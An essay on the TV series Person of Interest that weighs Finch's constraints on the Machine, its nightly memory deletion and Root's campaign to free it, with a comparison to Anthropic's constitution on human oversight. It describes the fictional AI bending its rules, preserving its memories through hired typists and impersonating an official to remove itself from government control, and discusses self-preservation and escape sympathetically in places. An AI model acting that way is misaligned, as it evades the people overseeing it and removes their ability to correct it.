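Another constraint dates from September 2003. To test the Machine, Finch took it to a casino in Atlantic City, where it watched him play blackjack and texted him the best move. It lost at first, corrected its strategy, and won him $250,000, which he deliberately lost again. The next day it kept texting him "STAY", which in blackjack means taking no more cards. Finch thought this was a bug, but the Machine was warning him about a car that was about to hit him. He told it that its purpose was to help people, not him, and wrote rules to stop it from doing this again. The rules seem meant to keep it impartial, since a system that watches everyone and has a favorite could easily sacrifice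 others for him. Root, puzzled, asked Finch why the Machine hadn't protected him from her, and these rules explain why.

The harshest constraint is the nightly deletion. At midnight the Machine erases its own memories along with the irrelevant cases, and 1.618 seconds later it rebuilds itself from its core code and the relevant numbers. A flashback in the fifth season dates this decision to 2006. Ingram thought it cruel and told Finch that "memories make us who we are". Finch struggled with it too, but argued that letting the Machine evolve beyond what he had coded was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

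Finch gives Root a different reason in "The Contingency". SpoilerTV reports that he closed off the Machine less because of the officials he gave it to than because he feared what he, Root and people like them might do if they controlled it. He is honest to include himself. This is a good answer to Root because even a perfect tool is dangerous in the hands of a gifted person who is sure of being right, so it would hold even if she were right about everything else.

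However, Finch's fear of people like Root is only a reason to refuse them access to the Machine and control over it. It would not be an objection to freeing the Machine if that could somehow be done without anyone taking charge of it. His argument from 2006 would still apply, because it concerns what the Machine might become.

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic explained why, for now, it wants its model Claude to put human oversight above even Claude's own ethical judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that because training is imperfect, a model may have harmful values or mistaken views, and people must be able to find and correct them. Finch had a similar worry in 2006, but he sealed the Machine so well that he couldn't correct it himself. Anthropic's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, also says that the company is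 unsure whether Claude has any moral status.

### Reese's bargain with the Machine

The rule against favoring Finch gets its hardest test when Root kidnaps him. The Machine searches for Finch and uses facial recognition to find him with Root in Wilmington, Delaware. But it doesn't tell Reese, and gives Reese Leon Tao's number instead.

Reese works out what is happening and refuses to continue. "I'm not doing this anymore," he tells the Machine in Person of Interest Wiki's *The Contingency*, explaining that Finch is his friend and saved his life. A payphone rings, and the voice reads out nine words in three groups: Ayacucho, Golf, Papa; Deterministic, Hotel, Sierra; Camera, Sierra, Kilo. In each group, the first word comes from a book's title and the other two stand for its author's initials. The books' shelf numbers, 498, 003 and 145, together form Hanna Frey's Social Security number, 498-00-3145.

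Viewers disagreed about what this meant. In J-Sun's *2.02*, a science-fiction forum thread, one viewer took the new number as a sign that the Machine was already doing what it wanted. Another replied that it was still in its prison and hadn't gained the total freedom of HAL or Skynet, the murderous computers in *2001* and the *Terminator* films.

Root and Finch each have a point. A number normally belongs to someone who is about to kill or be killed, but Hanna had been dead for twenty-one years, so the Machine was using the code for a purpose Finch had not intended. It still kept to the form he had prescribed. Although it had recently seen Finch on camera, it gave Reese a puzzle that took him to Texas instead of telling him where to look.

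The Machine may not even have broken the spirit of the rule. If Reese stopped working, people he could have saved would die, so helping him find Finch was also a way to keep helping everyone else. A good employee might interpret an order this way when following it literally would defeat its purpose. That gives Root some support, since it takes more judgment than one would expect from "just a machine". It is also awkward for her, because the Machine used this judgment to help the man who was hunting her, and TV Tropes notes her dismay in "Bad Code" when she realizes it. She had assumed that the Machine needed rescuing, and apparently hadn't considered that it might prefer Finch's side to hers.

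### The deletions in "Zero Day"

Root returns at the end of the second season. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, has infected the Machine with a virus to crash it. The Machine is programmed to call a particular payphone after a crash and give whoever answers complete access for twenty-four hours. Root forces Finch to help her reach the payphone first by threatening his fiancée, Grace.

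The emergency call is hard to reconcile with Finch's fear of people like Root, because it would give the Machine to whoever answered. Doux Reviews called it "a stupid plan" and asked what would have happened if he had died.

On the way, Root and Finch find an office full of people typing strings of characters into computers. The Machine has hired them under the name of Ernest Thornhill, a businessman it invented. Each night, before its memories are deleted, it prints them out in encrypted form, and the next day the typists re-enter them. Root is appalled when Finch explains why the Machine needs to do this. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* quotes her as saying, "You killed it every night."

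One reader at Doux Reviews calculated that a terabyte of data would fill over 200 million pages, and that about two million typists would need a day to enter it. The Machine must therefore have saved only a small selection. Another reader asked how it could recognize a terrorist plot with only one day's memory. This is a serious objection to Finch's design, even for someone who doesn't care about the Machine's welfare.

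Many viewers changed their minds about Root at this point. Gizmodo's reviewer decided that she wasn't as wrong as she had seemed, because the Machine was "clearly" a form of life with an instinct for survival. The Doux Reviews critic was not persuaded. She compared Root to activists who free laboratory monkeys and said that freeing monkeys makes far more sense, though she admitted that she kept writing "he" for the Machine.

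We object to hurting monkeys because they suffer, not because they are good at predicting people. A mouse can suffer too, though it couldn't predict a murder, and a system might predict murders and feel nothing. In "The Contingency", Root argues from the Machine's intelligence to its being alive without addressing whether it can feel, which she would need to show to call its treatment cruel.

The typists are better evidence than the predictions, but they don't settle the matter either. Bostrom points out that almost any agent with a long-term goal has a reason to keep itself going, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can't pursue the goal if it no longer exists. The Machine was under attack and had people to protect, so it needed its memories whether or not losing them felt like anything.

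Its attachment to Finch is harder to explain away. He says that it had "imprinted" on him as a child does on a parent, and that this is why he introduced the deletions. By now he has stopped insisting that it is only a machine. Doux Reviews quotes a line, evidently his, that places the truth "somewhere in the middle" between Root's view and his. If he believes this, he has much more to justify than he did in "The Contingency". Erasing a system's memory every night is ordinary maintenance if the system feels nothing but terrible if it does, and Finch did it for years without knowing whether the Machine could feel. The danger he feared was real, as his earlier versions had shown, but he should have used the mildest precaution that would work, and he never shows that the deletions met that standard. When he rebuilds the Machine in 2015, he swears not to make the same mistake again.

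### The empty vault in "God Mode"

Finch splits the emergency call, so Root and Reese both get their day of full access. A viewer in MetaFilter's discussion of the episode noticed that Reese uses the Machine as a tool, asking it for cars and targets, whereas Root talks to it as an equal. This gives some support to her claim that she doesn't want control, as does her spending the day looking for the Machine when she could have made herself rich or powerful. But she also uses what it tells her to frighten Lawrence Szilard, the engineer who installed it, by hinting that his daughter is in danger.

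Finch takes Root to the nuclear site in Washington State where the government had put the Machine. The vault is empty apart from a caretaker and some leftover wires. The Machine had called the site in the voice of a senior official and ordered its own removal, piece by piece over five weeks, so that it never had to stop working. Finch tells Root that he has already set it free. She doesn't believe him and is about to shoot him when Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin who has joined Reese, shoots her in the shoulder.

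Finch's explanation shows that he had already arranged for the Machine's release when he refused Root in Maryland. He objected to her being the one to release it. He had designed the Machine to accept changes when somebody attacked it. Expecting an attack sooner or later, he made sure the attackers would build their virus on code he had written, and hid instructions in it that would let the Machine protect itself. The laptop carrying the code was already in circulation when Reese worked for the CIA, before he met Finch.

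Finch also now admits that he gave the Machine to the wrong people, as Root had said in "Bad Code" when she called him "the man who sold the world", but "to the wrong people". Her phrase suggests that there might have been right ones, and corrupt owners are normally a reason to look for better ones. That was very difficult here because the program was secret, and the government killed Ingram when he planned to tell a reporter about it in 2010. With no honest authority to appeal to, Finch had a much stronger case for release than the one Root made in "The Contingency", where she didn't consider any alternative.

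Finch's method had victims. While the virus was spreading, the Machine gave out numbers too late, and the wiki lists four people who died as a result, including a detective, Bill Szymanski. Then no numbers came for ten days, and murders in New York rose. Finch also blames himself for the death of Jessica, a woman Reese had loved, and admits that he knew somebody might get hurt. Root might well have been more reckless, but freeing the Machine Finch's way also harmed people who knew nothing about it.

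It is less clear how much freedom Finch gave the Machine, a question also raised in the MetaFilter thread because the Machine was still saving its memories on paper after it had begun to move. It could choose its location and whom to contact, but Finch had evidently not removed every constraint. He warns the officials that it will send them numbers only if it wants to. A few days later, a payphone rings for him and Reese, the government gets a new number, and Root gets a call in the psychiatric hospital where she is held. The Machine has gone back to work, even for the people Root thought it needed to escape. They no longer control it, but they could still misuse the information it gives them.

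### What "made it work"

By the third season Root has the access to the Machine that she asked for in "Bad Code", but she takes instructions from it through an earpiece and carries out its missions. In "Root Path" it keeps directing her to save Cyrus Wells, the survivor of an office shooting she once arranged. Close to tears, she asks Finch how much damage he had to do to the Machine before it would care so much about people. "That's what made it work," he replies, as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Machine is on the warpath, on Person of Interest*, denying that he damaged it at all.

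This is Finch's best answer to her, better than the one he gave in Maryland. Root thought he had damaged a perfect intelligence by making it care about flawed people. But the Machine's job is to save people, and if it didn't care about them it would be useless or even harmful, however well it predicted them. Finch's answer also explains why the Machine's release went well, since he had taught it to care long before he let it go.

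Mark Watches suggested that the Machine was now teaching Root what it had learned from Finch. It had also given Wells's number to Finch's team, perhaps in case Root didn't learn the lesson. She does learn it, choosing to comfort Wells rather than chase the computer chip everyone else in the building is after.

The chip is for Samaritan, a rival artificial intelligence that Decima wants to switch on. Root sets out to destroy it, which shows that she no longer thinks, if she ever did, that a system deserves to be free just because it is intelligent.

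Root never stops pressing Finch to loosen his rules on the Machine. In TVLine's 2016 interview *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Secrets Behind Episode 100's*, Greg Plageman says Root had "always implored" Finch to make the Machine more assertive in the war with Samaritan. He calls the Machine her first love and says she always believed that people were bad code. His summary leaves out what she learned from Wells, and it doesn't quite fit her death, when she takes a bullet meant for Finch. Plageman says she sacrificed herself because Finch was important as the Machine's father, but by then he was also her friend.

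Finch had some reason to be slow to free the Machine. When he restarts it in the fifth season with fewer constraints, it misjudges his friends, sends an assassin after Reese, and hurts Root through an implant in her ear. Finch corrects it by showing it the people they have saved together, which he can do only because he is in the room with it.

Before her death, Root writes defenses into the Machine that would let it fight Samaritan. According to the wiki, she respects Finch's wishes and makes the defenses depend on his permission, although she once kidnapped him to free the Machine from such constraints. After she dies, the Machine takes her voice with Finch's agreement. Near the end of the series, Finch has to decide whether to release a computer virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. He learns that the Machine could have released it without him but left the choice to him.
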